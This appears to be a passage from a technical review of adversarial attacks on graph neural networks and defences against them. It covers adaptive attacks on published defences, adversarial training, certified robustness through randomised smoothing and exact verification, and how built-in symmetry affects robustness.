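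Other defences change the architecture. GNNGuard filters edges by similarity at every layer, with a threshold of 0.1, so it has the same weakness as Jaccard-GCN. RobustGCN gives uncertain neighbours less weight, which helps only if false neighbours look uncertain. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the mean over neighbours with a smooth version of the median. In the earlier example of a node with two genuine neighbours, one false neighbour with the value −4 made the mean negative, but the median stays at 1. Three such neighbours bring the median down to −1.5. A median therefore relies on genuine neighbours outnumbering false ones, so nodes with few neighbours are again the easiest to flip.

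Another architectural defence limits the network's sensitivity. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) describes GCORN, a GCN whose training pushes the weight matrices towards being orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix preserves lengths, so it passes on a change of size 0.1 in a node's features without amplifying it. GCORN is meant to defend against attacks on features, but an attacker can still make a larger change, or many small ones that add up.

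Some defences change only the training, not the graph or the layers. GRAND blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes, spreads the remaining features along the edges, and trains the network to make the same prediction for several versions produced this way. It relies on random damage preparing the network for deliberate damage, but attackers search for edits that random damage rarely resembles. Adversarial training instead trains the network on deliberate edits.

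Many of these methods also depend on homophily, the tendency of neighbouring nodes to be alike. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *GJDNet* that attacks tend to reverse a graph's usual pattern. They join dissimilar nodes in graphs where neighbours are normally alike, and similar nodes in graphs where neighbours normally differ. If neighbours normally differ, a filter that removes dissimilar neighbours deletes genuine edges and keeps the false ones.

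### How SVD-GCN misses the edges that matter

SVD-GCN shows why testing a defence with an attack that doesn't account for it overstates its robustness. The method writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the strongest few. The number it keeps is the *rank* of the cleaned matrix.

Suppose a graph has a hub joined to four other nodes, and two more nodes, X and Y, with no edges. The hub and its neighbours produce two patterns of strength 2, and the cleaning keeps two patterns. The attacker may add one edge.

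- **X–Y.** This edge adds two patterns of strength 1. They are weaker than the hub's, so the cleaning removes the edge completely.
- **Hub–X.** The hub now has five neighbours, and its two patterns grow in strength to √5 ≈ 2.24. The cleaning keeps both, and the false edge with them.

If a test tries only edges like X–Y, the defence looks perfect. But an attacker who knows about the cleaning can connect X to the hub instead, and the defence won't stop it.

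Finding such edges in a large graph is harder, because the gradient of the cleaning step is too unstable to guide a search. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, replaced it with an estimate of how much of each new edge would survive:

W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj)/2,

where P is the matrix that projects onto the patterns the cleaning keeps. In the example, P_ii is 1 for the hub, 0.25 for each of its neighbours and 0 for X and Y. This gives hub–X a weight of 0.5 and X–Y a weight of 0. The estimate is rough, since the cleaning in fact keeps hub–X at full strength, but it steers the search away from edges that would disappear. On real graphs, the resulting attacks also favoured nodes with many neighbours.

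The attacks used the weights only while searching. For the final test, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the unmodified defence on the edited graph. On Cora-ML, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 24 per cent when they changed 2.5 per cent of the edges before training, and to 9 per cent when they changed 5 per cent after training.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues recount that a 2018 study broke seven of nine published defences for image networks, most of which had only made gradients useless to the attacker. Graph researchers mostly did not change their tests in response. When Mujkanovic and colleagues collected 49 defences for graph networks from major conferences and journals, they found that almost none of the designers had tested their own defence against an adaptive attack.

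They then attacked seven of the 49: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GNNGuard, RobustGCN, Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND. They chose these before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited defence of each type. They also tuned each defence, and an undefended GCN, to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on unedited data, so a weak result was unlikely to come from poor settings.

The tests used two citation graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer. Global attacks could change up to 15 per cent of the edges. Targeted attacks could make up to twice as many edits as the target had neighbours. For comparison, Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested each defence in the usual way, by finding edits that fooled an ordinary GCN and applying them unchanged to the defended network.

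To avoid choosing a single edit budget, they scored each network by the area under its curve of accuracy against number of edits. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, because a defended network that falls below that accuracy does worse than one that doesn't use the graph at all.

Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40 per cent on average compared with the transferred edits. Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC were still more robust than the GCN in some settings, but by a smaller margin than their designers had reported. The ranking also depended on the dataset, with GRAND doing better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

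The successful attacks varied by defence. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. This makes sense for a defence like GNNGuard, because a filter can remove false edges but cannot restore genuine ones. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tried each global attack on all the networks, the attack designed for a network was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases.

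First versions of the attacks on Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN took only about half an hour and three days, respectively. The attack on ProGNN needed several changes at once, partly because edits that worked against one training run often failed when training started from different random weights. Searching for edits using several trained copies solved this.

Most of the defences were too slow for larger graphs, so the study's main results come from two small, homophilous ones. The study also covers only changes to edges, and six of the seven defences were never intended to resist changes to features.

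### A procedure for adaptive testing

Mujkanovic and colleagues turned their experience into six steps that anyone proposing a defence can follow:

1. **Find out what blocks the edits.** A filter, a penalty in training and a new way of aggregating messages call for different attacks.
2. **Try simple attacks.** Apply edits that fooled a similar network. For a single target, test every possible change to its own edges and its neighbours' edges, make the most harmful one, and repeat.
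3. **Run a gradient attack on the defended network itself.** Start with a fast method such as FGA, then use PGD. For poisoning, calculate how edits affect the whole training process, as Metattack does.
4. **Repair the gradients.** Replace or switch off any part of the defence that makes them zero or unstable, but only during the search. Test the edits on the complete defence.
5. **Choose an objective that rewards new mistakes.** The usual training loss can grow without producing any.
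6. **Tune the attack.** Vary its step size, number of steps and starting point, and keep the strongest result for each budget.

The fifth step matters most in global attacks. Suppose there are two classes, and the loss for a node is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Lowering p from 0.10 to 0.01 for a node that is already misclassified raises the loss by 2.3. Lowering it from 0.60 to 0.49 for another node raises the loss by only 0.2 but changes the prediction. An attack that maximises the loss would use its budget on the first node. Mujkanovic and colleagues used an objective that levels off once a node is misclassified.

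They also published their edited graphs as a quick preliminary test. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust in the worst case, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs edited specifically to attack it.

Even the full procedure can only show that a defence fails. Its result is an upper limit on robustness, which a better attack may lower. Two of the seven defences had already faced adaptive attacks from their own designers. The attack on SVD-GCN did much less damage than the later attacks. Soft-Median-GDC had faced gradient attacks applied directly to the network, but Mujkanovic and colleagues still found stronger edits.

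### Why GNNGuard did well in the 2026 benchmark

GNNGuard was one of the seven defences whose reported robustness shrank under adaptive attack. Yet it did best in Ngo and colleagues' tests on citation graphs, with GRAND second. A single edit misled GNNGuard on an average of 5.0 per cent of targets when made after training (evasion) and 5.9 per cent when made before (poisoning). Defences in general also lowered Nettack's average success rate over all budgets, from 49.1 to 32.2 per cent for evasion and from 53.6 to 23.6 per cent for poisoning.

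The two studies consider different attackers. Ngo and colleagues examined what happens when neither side knows the other's method, whereas Mujkanovic and colleagues examined the worst that an attacker with complete knowledge could do. The benchmark's best results for GNNGuard are also for a budget of one edit, while Mujkanovic and colleagues combined results over a range of budgets.

For the benchmark, Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD directly on the defended networks, and found only marginal differences from the version that used an ordinary GCN. This does not show that GNNGuard resists informed attackers, because running a standard attack on a defended network covers only the third of the six steps. GNNGuard's filter can make the gradient zero for edges between dissimilar nodes, so the search gets no information about them. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rearrange the filter during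 the search to get a useful gradient for every edge, and enlarge a small constant that was causing numerical errors.

The benchmark's figures are more relevant to a bank that keeps its fraud detector secret and expects attackers to use ready-made tools. The adaptive results are a better guide if the software is public or the attacker can study the system for months. They are also the safer choice for a designer who cannot predict the attacker, since secrecy can fail after the system is in use.

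An attack can also have a low success rate because the defence has broken down, as GNNGuard did when it removed every edge of the Chameleon graph. Under the scoring used by Mujkanovic and colleagues, a network without edges would score about zero for global attacks instead of perfect, because it can do no better than a network designed to ignore edges.

### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. It searches for the edits within a budget that raise the network's loss the most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the edited graph. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that solve

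min_θ max_(A′) loss(f_θ(A′, X), y),

where A′ ranges over all adjacency matrices within the budget, X holds the node features and y the labels.

Mujkanovic and colleagues left adversarial training out of their tests for three reasons. It needs a clean graph to start from, and may reinforce the damage if an attacker has already poisoned the graph. An adaptive poisoning attack would have to include every attack performed during training in its calculations, which takes enormous compute. They also judged that the robustness gains reported until then came from additional techniques, such as training a network on its own predictions.

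The search is expensive for the defender too. If it takes ten gradient steps, each update of the weights costs about ten times as much as before. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this for attacks on features, by deriving a formula for the worst change. Their formula applies to a GCN without its nonlinearities, under a limit γ on the sum of all the squared changes. The best attack moves every node's features in the same direction, the one that the network's weights amplify most. The size of the change at node i is

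√γ · √(d_i + 1) / √(Σ_j (d_j + 1)),

where d_i is the number of neighbours of node i. On the three-node path, d + 1 is 2, 3 and 2. With γ = 7, the changes have sizes 1.41, 1.73 and 1.41. Repeated averaging with the GCN's weights leaves this pattern at full strength, however many layers there are, whereas it shrinks most other patterns.

Mafi and colleagues used this formula to build a training method, SepAT, that keeps the network's output stable in that one direction. They report that it recovered a substantial part of the accuracy lost to their own attack on Cora and Citeseer. This is weak evidence about how SepAT handles other attacks on features, because the attack and the training both came from the same formula. The derivation does not cover changes to edges.

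### Hardening an intrusion detector

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to a problem with a realistic attacker in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*. Their graph has a node for each network endpoint and an edge for each communication between two endpoints, with features such as duration and number of bytes. A version of GraphSAGE labels each edge as harmless or malicious. The attacker controls a few machines inside the network and cannot see the detector or its training data. To avoid detection, the attacker uses those machines to open harmless connections to randomly chosen machines, which changes the graph around the malicious edges.

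The defence generates its training examples without searching for the worst edits:

1. Train the detector on unaltered traffic for 100 passes.
2. Copy some harmless communications and attach the copies to endpoints that have very few connections, leaving the other features unchanged.
3. Train for another 100 passes on the original and copied traffic, adding more copies every 20 passes.

The clearest improvement was for a botnet called Menti. Without an attack, both the ordinary and the hardened detector found all of its traffic. When the attacker added harmless connections, the ordinary detector found 2.7% of the traffic on average, and the hardened one found 92.6%. Gains were also large for several other threats, though no hardened detector found everything.

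The defence had little effect on the detector's average performance on unaltered traffic. Across five botnets, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.959 to 0.962. For one of them, Virut, the detector found 94.4 per cent of malicious traffic instead of 91.3, but the share of alarms that were false rose from about 2 to about 5 per cent. Security staff have to investigate each alarm, so even a small rise in false alarms can matter.

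Menti was the best case, and the test closely resembled the training because both added harmless communications between machines that had not previously been in contact. Galli and colleagues took their three types of attack from earlier work and did not redesign them for the hardened detector. An attacker who knew about the training might choose which machines to contact, or how much data to send, so that the new connections looked unlike the training copies. Galli and colleagues warn that adversarial training generally works only against predictable attacks similar to its examples, and can give a false sense of security.

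### Whether newer defences face adaptive attacks

At least some recent defences still have not been tested against adaptive attacks. One is the method in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025), which removes the 20 per cent of edges that seem most sensitive to small changes. The method trains a GCN, builds a second graph that joins nodes with similar learned states, and compares it with the original. Edges whose endpoints are far apart in this comparison are removed first.

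Wang tested the pruned graph by connecting correctly classified papers in Citeseer to papers that had similar learned states but belonged to other classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the strongest attack possible under these rules, which added 678 edges.

| Edges added | None | 5% | 10% | 14.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 68.4 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
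| Pruned graph | 66.2 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

Wang calls the attack "model-aware", but the model it uses is a GCN trained on the original graph. The same edges were then added to the pruned graph, so the attack didn't account for the pruning. The attack was also weak, since even its strongest version lowered the undefended network's accuracy by only 2.2 points, as much as pruning did without any attack. Under that strongest attack, accuracy was 0.1 points higher with the pruned graph, a difference of one paper in the standard test set of 1,000.

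An adaptive attack would add edges before the pruning step and search for ones that survive it. It would also retrain the GCN after each attempt, because changing the graph changes the learned states and therefore which edges the defence removes.

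## Proving that a prediction cannot be changed

If an attack changes a prediction with five edits, the prediction withstands at most four. A failed attack shows much less, because a better search might have succeeded. A *certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the prediction, so it gives a lower bound on how many edits the prediction withstands. If a certificate for the same prediction covers all changes of up to two edits, the true limit is two, three or four.

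The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Suppose a network classifies 80 per cent of nodes correctly, an attack lowers this to 55 per cent, and certificates cover 30 per cent of the nodes, all correctly classified. The network's accuracy under the worst possible attack is then between 30 and 55 per cent, provided the attack and the certificates use the same network and budget.

Built-in symmetry already provides such a proof for renumbering the nodes, but edits to edges and features need other methods.

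### Voting over randomly altered copies

*Randomised smoothing* needs only a network's outputs, so it works with any architecture. It treats the graph as a long list of zeros and ones, such as the entries of the adjacency matrix, and goes through five steps:

1. Make a copy of the graph, flipping each entry at random with a fixed probability.
2. Run the network on the copy and record the class it predicts for the target node.
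3. Repeat this many times and take the most common class as the final prediction.
4. Estimate the *majority share*, the proportion of all possible copies that give this class.
5. Calculate how low the share could fall after hostile edits. If it stays above one half, the edits cannot change the final prediction.

The last step is possible because random copies of the original graph and of the edited graph overlap. Suppose the flip probability is 0.2, the majority share is 0.9, and the attacker flips one entry. That entry has its original value in 80 per cent of the original graph's copies, but in only 20 per cent of the edited graph's copies. In the worst case, the network predicts the leading class for all copies with the original value and for only enough of the others to bring the total to 0.9. After the edit, the first group's contribution shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2. Copies in the second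 group become four times as common, so their contribution grows from 0.1 to 0.4. The share is therefore at least 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, still a majority, which certifies the prediction against one flip.

With two hostile flips, there are three kinds of copy.

| Attacked entries with their original value | Copies of the original graph | Copies of the edited graph | Leading class before | Leading class after, at worst |
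|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The guaranteed share is only 0.30, so the method cannot certify the prediction against two flips. There may still be no successful attack, because the calculation covers every possible network with a majority share of 0.9, and the real one may be more robust than the worst of them.

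At this flip probability, the majority share must exceed 0.875 to certify one flip, 0.969 for two and 0.992 for three. The program can only estimate the share from a sample, so it uses the lowest value consistent with the results at a chosen confidence level. If 90 of 100 copies give the leading class, the true share could be as low as about 0.81 at 99 per cent confidence, which is too low to certify one flip. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies give that class, the lower limit is about 0.89, which is high enough to certify one flip.

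Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, used a million copies and 99 per cent confidence, so each certificate has up to a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. They also greatly reduced the work in the final step, because their table needs only one more row than the number of hostile edits, whatever the size of the graph. An earlier method could need a number of rows that grows with the fourth power of the number of nodes. Certifying all the test nodes of Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes, took less than 25 minutes.

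### Separate rates for adding and deleting

Flipping every entry at the same rate swamps a real graph with false edges. Cora has a little over 5,000 edges, so almost all of its 3.7 million pairs of nodes are unconnected. A rate of 0.2 would delete about 1,000 edges and add about 732,000. Even a rate of 0.01 would give each paper about 27 false neighbours, compared with about four real ones. That rate would also certify almost nothing, because a majority share of 0.9 would guarantee a share of only 0.009 after an attacker flipped one entry.

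Bojchevski and colleagues therefore used one rate for adding entries and another for deleting them. They applied this to words as well as edges. A typical abstract in Cora-ML contains about 51 of the 2,879 words in the vocabulary. Adding absent words at a rate of 0.01 and deleting present ones at a rate of 0.6 adds about 28 words to each abstract and removes about 30. For a majority share of 0.9, the same worst-case calculation as before gives these guaranteed shares:

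| Hostile edits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Words added | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

These rates certify the prediction against three deletions but only one addition. Each word in the original abstract is already missing from 60 per cent of the random copies, so the sample shows how the network behaves without it. After an attacker adds a false word, 40 per cent of the copies contain it. Only 1 per cent of the original copies did, so the sample shows little about how the network responds to it.

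In Bojchevski and colleagues' tests on a GCN, using separate rates greatly increased the number of word changes the method could certify. The table gives the largest certified budget, averaged over nodes, for deletions alone and for additions alone.

| Rate of adding | Rate of deleting | Certified deletions | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
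| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.7 | 2.1 |

On Cora-ML, accuracy on unedited data differed by at most 2 per cent across the noise rates they compared for words, and some noise improved it. They trained the network on randomly altered graphs too, so that it could classify such copies reliably. Higher noise rates allowed larger budgets to be certified, but for fewer nodes.

Changes to edges were harder to certify than changes to words. Added edges were the hardest, since a few false neighbours can easily outweigh a paper's real ones. Accuracy also fell as the rates for edges rose. One test covered words and edges together, with rates for edges of 0.00002 for adding and 0.4 for deleting. On Cora-ML, this adds about 79 edges and deletes about 3,200 of the 7,981. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three networks they tested was really robust, especially to changes in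 edges. The graph attention network was the most robust to changed words, while APPNP, which makes a prediction for each node and then spreads it along the edges, was the most robust to changed edges.

When the random copies were made only by deleting edges, many more nodes could be certified against deletions. Such certificates are useful even if the attacker can only add edges. If a graph may already contain three false edges, deleting them would restore the clean graph, so a certificate against three deletions shows that the trained network would give the same answer on the clean graph.

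Researchers still use this method to compare defences. Abbahaddou applied it to GCORN, the GCN with nearly orthonormal weights, and found that it had higher certified accuracy on Cora than an ordinary GCN for every budget of feature changes. Certified accuracy, unlike an attack's success rate, does not depend on how well anyone searched for harmful edits.

### Checking every possible edit

Smoothing certifies the majority vote rather than the original network, and its worst-case calculation does not account for how the network works. *Exact verification* uses the network's weights either to find a harmful edit within the budget or to prove that none exists. It can therefore settle cases where attacks find no harmful edit and certificates cannot rule one out. However, the number of possible edits can grow exponentially with the number of edges.

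Earlier tools translate the problem into a *mixed-integer program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables, such as whether an edge is present, must be whole numbers. They then pass it to a general-purpose solver. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replaced the solver with two quick checks that may fail to give an answer. Their tool, Roblight, marks every edge that the attacker could change as unknown and proceeds as follows:

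1. Run the network with the unknown edges as they were in the original graph. If the prediction has changed, the tool has found an attack.
2. Calculate upper and lower limits on every node's state that hold however the unknown edges are filled in. If the original class stays ahead even in the worst case, no attack exists among these graphs.
3. If neither check gives an answer, choose an unknown edge, preferably near the target. Consider the graphs with and without it separately, and repeat.

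For example, suppose a node belongs to class A if its neighbours' values have a positive sum. The values are 3, 2, 2 and −1, and the attacker may delete two edges. The limits in the second step ignore this budget, so they give a lower bound of −1 and the check is inconclusive. The tool then splits on the edge to the neighbour with the value 3. If that edge stays, the sum is at least 3 − 1 = 2, which is safe. If it is deleted, the lower bound is again −1, so the tool splits on the edge to a neighbour with the value 2. Keeping that edge gives a sum of at least 2 − 1 = 1. Deleting it uses up the budget, so the other 2 must stay and the sum is 2 − 1 = 1. The prediction is therefore safe, and the tool needed five checks instead of trying all 11 possible graphs.

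Lu and colleagues tested networks with four layers, 32 numbers in each hidden state, and sum, maximum or mean aggregation. Earlier tools had not worked consistently beyond three layers. The five graphs for node classification ranged from 183 to 3,312 nodes, and the attacker had a budget of one, two, five or ten edge deletions. The table compares Roblight on Cora with GNNev, a recent tool that uses a commercial solver. Both tools were given 10,832 problems, one for each combination of node and budget, with 300 seconds per problem.

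| Aggregation | Roblight, solved | Average seconds | GNNev, solved | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10,826 | 0.22 | 8,122 | 23.3 |
| Maximum | 10,813 | 0.36 | 7,092 | 93.6 |
| Mean | 10,832 | 0.11 | 7,473 | 24.0 |

The averages cover only solved problems, so they leave out many of the cases that were hardest for GNNev. Much of Roblight's speed comes from storing the states it has already calculated and updating only those that a changed edge can affect.

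Lu and colleagues also calculated the exact limit for each node. For the network with sum aggregation on Cora, deleting one well-chosen edge changed the prediction for 580 of the 2,708 nodes. Another 349 withstood any single deletion but not every pair, and 315 had limits between two and seven. The tool timed out on 17 nodes and listed the other 1,447 as robust without a limit, presumably because no deletions could change their predicted class. Many nodes have few edges to delete, since the average paper in this directed version of Cora has two incoming edges.

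Predictions were much less robust when the attacker could also add edges. On MUTAG, a set of 188 small molecules, the attacker's budget ranged from one to five edits. The network with sum aggregation was robust in only 58 of 1,128 problems, and Roblight took an average of 0.14 seconds per problem. These networks classify whole molecules, so the result isn't directly comparable with the Cora result, but it agrees with Bojchevski and colleagues' finding that robustness to added edges is the hardest to certify.

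Lu and colleagues say the scalability of exact tools is still extremely limited. They knew of no exact tool with reported results for networks larger than theirs. Roblight also does not cover changes to features.

### Certifying many nodes at once

A certificate for one node assumes the attacker can spend the entire budget on it. Adding up such certificates overstates the possible damage across a whole graph, because the attacker has to use the same edited graph to mislead the network on every node. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) addresses this by using the fact that, in a message-passing network, an edit affects only nodes within a few hops.

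Suppose ten nodes are so far apart that no edit can affect two of them. Each node's prediction is certified against one edit but not two, and the attacker can make six edits. The usual count, which includes only nodes individually certified against all six edits, is zero. But changing any one prediction takes at least two edits near that node, so six edits can change at most three predictions, and at least seven must stay the same. The collective certificate does not identify which seven, because the attacker chooses where to make the edits.

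The method works with different architectures and kinds of single-node certificate. For example, *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) finds the largest budget of feature changes for which it can certify each node, then passes these limits to a collective certifier. The benefit is greatest when the nodes' neighbourhoods overlap little. If one edit can affect most of the graph, the attacker can use it against many nodes at once.

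### Certifying against poisoned training data

Poisoning is harder to certify because every change to the training data produces a different trained network. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, avoid training them all by using the *neural tangent kernel*. For two nodes, this kernel measures how strongly a training step on one changes the network's output at the other. As a network becomes infinitely wide, training it with a suitable loss becomes equivalent to fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. With two classes, its output for a test node t is

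Σ_i y_i α_i Q_ti,

where y_i is +1 or −1 depending on the class of labelled node i, α_i is a weight set by training, and Q_ti is the kernel between the two nodes.

Suppose there is one labelled node in each class, both weights are 1, and the test node's similarities to them are 0.9 and 0.4. The output is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is positive, so the model predicts the first class. If poisoning can change each similarity by at most 0.2, the output is at least 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and the class cannot change. If it can change each by up to 0.3, the lower limit is −0.1 and the proof fails.

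Poisoning also changes the weights, so the method, QPCert, replaces the training step with the equations that the trained weights must satisfy. It then calculates limits on every similarity and solves a mixed-integer program to find the worst possible output. Treating the similarities as if they could vary independently makes the problem manageable, but it includes combinations that no real attack could produce, so QPCert may fail to certify a safe prediction. When Gosch and colleagues compared its guarantees with the results of an attack that differentiates through training, the two were close for small feature changes and further apart for larger ones.

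The program has two yes-or-no variables for each labelled node, so it suits graphs with few labels. The main tests used the two largest classes of Cora-ML and of WikiCS, with ten labelled nodes per class and 1,215 and 4,640 unlabelled nodes respectively. QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly change the features of every labelled node. In this test, all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than an ordinary network that ignored edges. Edges are the weak point in structural attacks, but here they helped against poisoned features, probably because averaging over clean neighbours dilutes the changes. GIN and GraphSAGE, which added up their neighbours' features in these tests, had the lowest certified accuracy of the graph networks.

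All of these results come from the equivalent support vector machine, so they apply directly only to infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has h units, the bound on the difference between its output and the support vector machine's shrinks roughly as ln h/√h, so widening that layer from 100 to 10,000 units reduces the bound only about fivefold.

An attacker may instead change the training labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues extended the kernel approach to this case in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). Their certificates are exact for infinitely wide networks, but by their account the method is practical only for graphs up to the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts the exact method's limit lower, at two classes and 20 to 40 labels in total, and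 presents a method that handles graphs and numbers of classes several orders of magnitude larger. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, the newer method's certified accuracy was close to the exact method's when the attacker could change 5 per cent of the labels, and higher at 10 per cent. With 20 labels, those percentages amount to only one and two labels.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate against three deleted edges does not cover a fourth deletion, an added edge, a changed word or a new node, such as an account that a fraudster opens. The budget therefore has to match the edits an attacker can make, but the methods above can often certify only a few.

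Most certificates also take the trained network as given. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) applied randomised smoothing after Metattack had poisoned the graphs. Such a certificate bounds the effect of further edits, but the poisoning may already have made the prediction wrong.

A prediction that provably cannot change can still be wrong. Bojchevski and colleagues mostly report the share of predictions they can certify, whether correct or not, so a network that gives every paper the same label would score 100 per cent. Gosch and colleagues instead report certified accuracy, which counts only predictions that were correct before the attack.

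Even certified accuracy assumes that the edits don't change the correct label. On the artificial graphs with weak features, a few added edges often did change it. When that happens, the certificate proves that the network is over-robust.

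## What symmetry protects against and what it does not

An equivariant network's design guarantees how its output changes under every transformation in its group, whereas certifying a graph network against even a few edits to its input can take a lot of computation. Some researchers hope that building in symmetry also makes a network harder to fool with changes that are not symmetries, but the evidence is mixed.

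### Changes along the orbit and away from it

Suppose a network is invariant under rotations and shifts. Smoothly rotating or shifting an image moves it along its orbit, the set of all its rotated and shifted copies. Any small change to the image splits into a part along the orbit and a part at right angles to it. If the change has length 1, these parts might have lengths 0.6 and 0.8. To a close approximation, only the second part affects the output.

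Symmetry leaves an attacker fewer directions in which to change an image and fool the network, but rotations and shifts of the plane remove only three of the 3,072 directions in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Symmetry under quarter turns alone removes none, because turning an image this way gives at most four separate images, with no series of small turns in the group connecting them.

Building a symmetry into a network does not protect it against other changes to its input. For example, rotating an image by a quarter turn changes neither the sum of its pixel values nor 1,000 times that sum, but the latter is 1,000 times as sensitive to a change in any pixel.

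Attacks that rotate and shift images show the same division. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, 2017) found that these attacks fooled leading image classifiers and that data augmentation gave relatively little protection. Following gradients did not reliably find the worst rotation or shift, so a tester should try many rotations and shifts directly. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2018) found that rotation-equivariant networks were much less vulnerable to geometric attacks than ordinary networks on three image datasets. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the equivariant networks had a large advantage against small rotations and shifts but only a marginal one against local distortions, which move an image out of its orbit.

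Training can also provide this protection. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) added a penalty for outputs that change when the image moves. Networks trained this way made fewer errors on the worst rotations and shifts than networks with built-in spatial symmetry.

### How shift invariance can shrink the margin

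Invariance can even make a network easier to fool. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two classes of one image each. Both images have 784 pixels and a grey background of zeros. One has a white dot, with the value 1, and the other has a black dot, with the value −1, in the same place.

An unconstrained linear classifier can look only at the pixel with the dot. Its boundary then lies halfway between the two images, at a distance of 1 from each. This distance is the *margin*. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the mean of the pixels or, equivalently, their sum, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. An attacker can bring the white dot's sum to zero by lowering every pixel by 1/784 ≈ 0.0013. The length of this change is

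√(784 × (1/784)²) = 1/√784 = 1/28 ≈ 0.036.

The margin is 28 times smaller, and the altered image looks the same as the original. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the margin would be 1/224.

Singla and colleagues proved that some nonlinear networks have the same weakness. Their proof covers infinitely wide, two-layer convolutional networks that have no constant terms, average over all positions at the end, and train on one image and its negative. These networks still separate the classes by the sum of the pixels. Real networks behaved similarly in tests on the dots. A change of about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, was enough to fool a shift-invariant network, while fooling a fully connected network, which has no built-in symmetry, took a change of about 1.

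However, a shift-invariant classifier can have a larger margin than this. One example adds the largest pixel value to the smallest, which gives 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. The smallest change that brings the white dot's score to zero lowers the dot to 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5, and its length is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. No classifier that recognises the dots in every position can guarantee a larger margin, because a white dot in one place and a black dot in another are only √2 apart, twice that length. A nonlinear network could therefore be both invariant and robust here, but training may not produce one.

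Singla and colleagues varied the padding of a one-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits. This raised the share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift from 18 per cent to 98 per cent, but the more shift-invariant versions were less robust to attack. Larger networks showed a similar pattern, with AlexNet and vision transformers less shift-invariant and more robust than the ResNets they were compared with. That comparison is weaker evidence because these networks also differ in many other ways.

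The effect can also be the opposite. Singla and colleagues trained networks on two artificial datasets with 50 examples per class and measured the average length of the change needed to make them misclassify an input.

| Training examples | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves of different frequencies | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a random pattern produces many new patterns. The invariant network has to put them all in the same class, which leaves less room, or margin, between the classes. Shifting a wave produces only a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, and the class already contains both. In another test, robustness depended more on the margin than on the number of dimensions the data filled. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance does harm when it shrinks the margin.

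### Trade-offs that come from training

*Can We Have It All?* (Kamath et al., 2021) found that training on larger rotations made both ordinary and group-equivariant networks easier to fool with small pixel changes. Training on larger pixel changes, in turn, made both kinds of network less robust to rotations and shifts.

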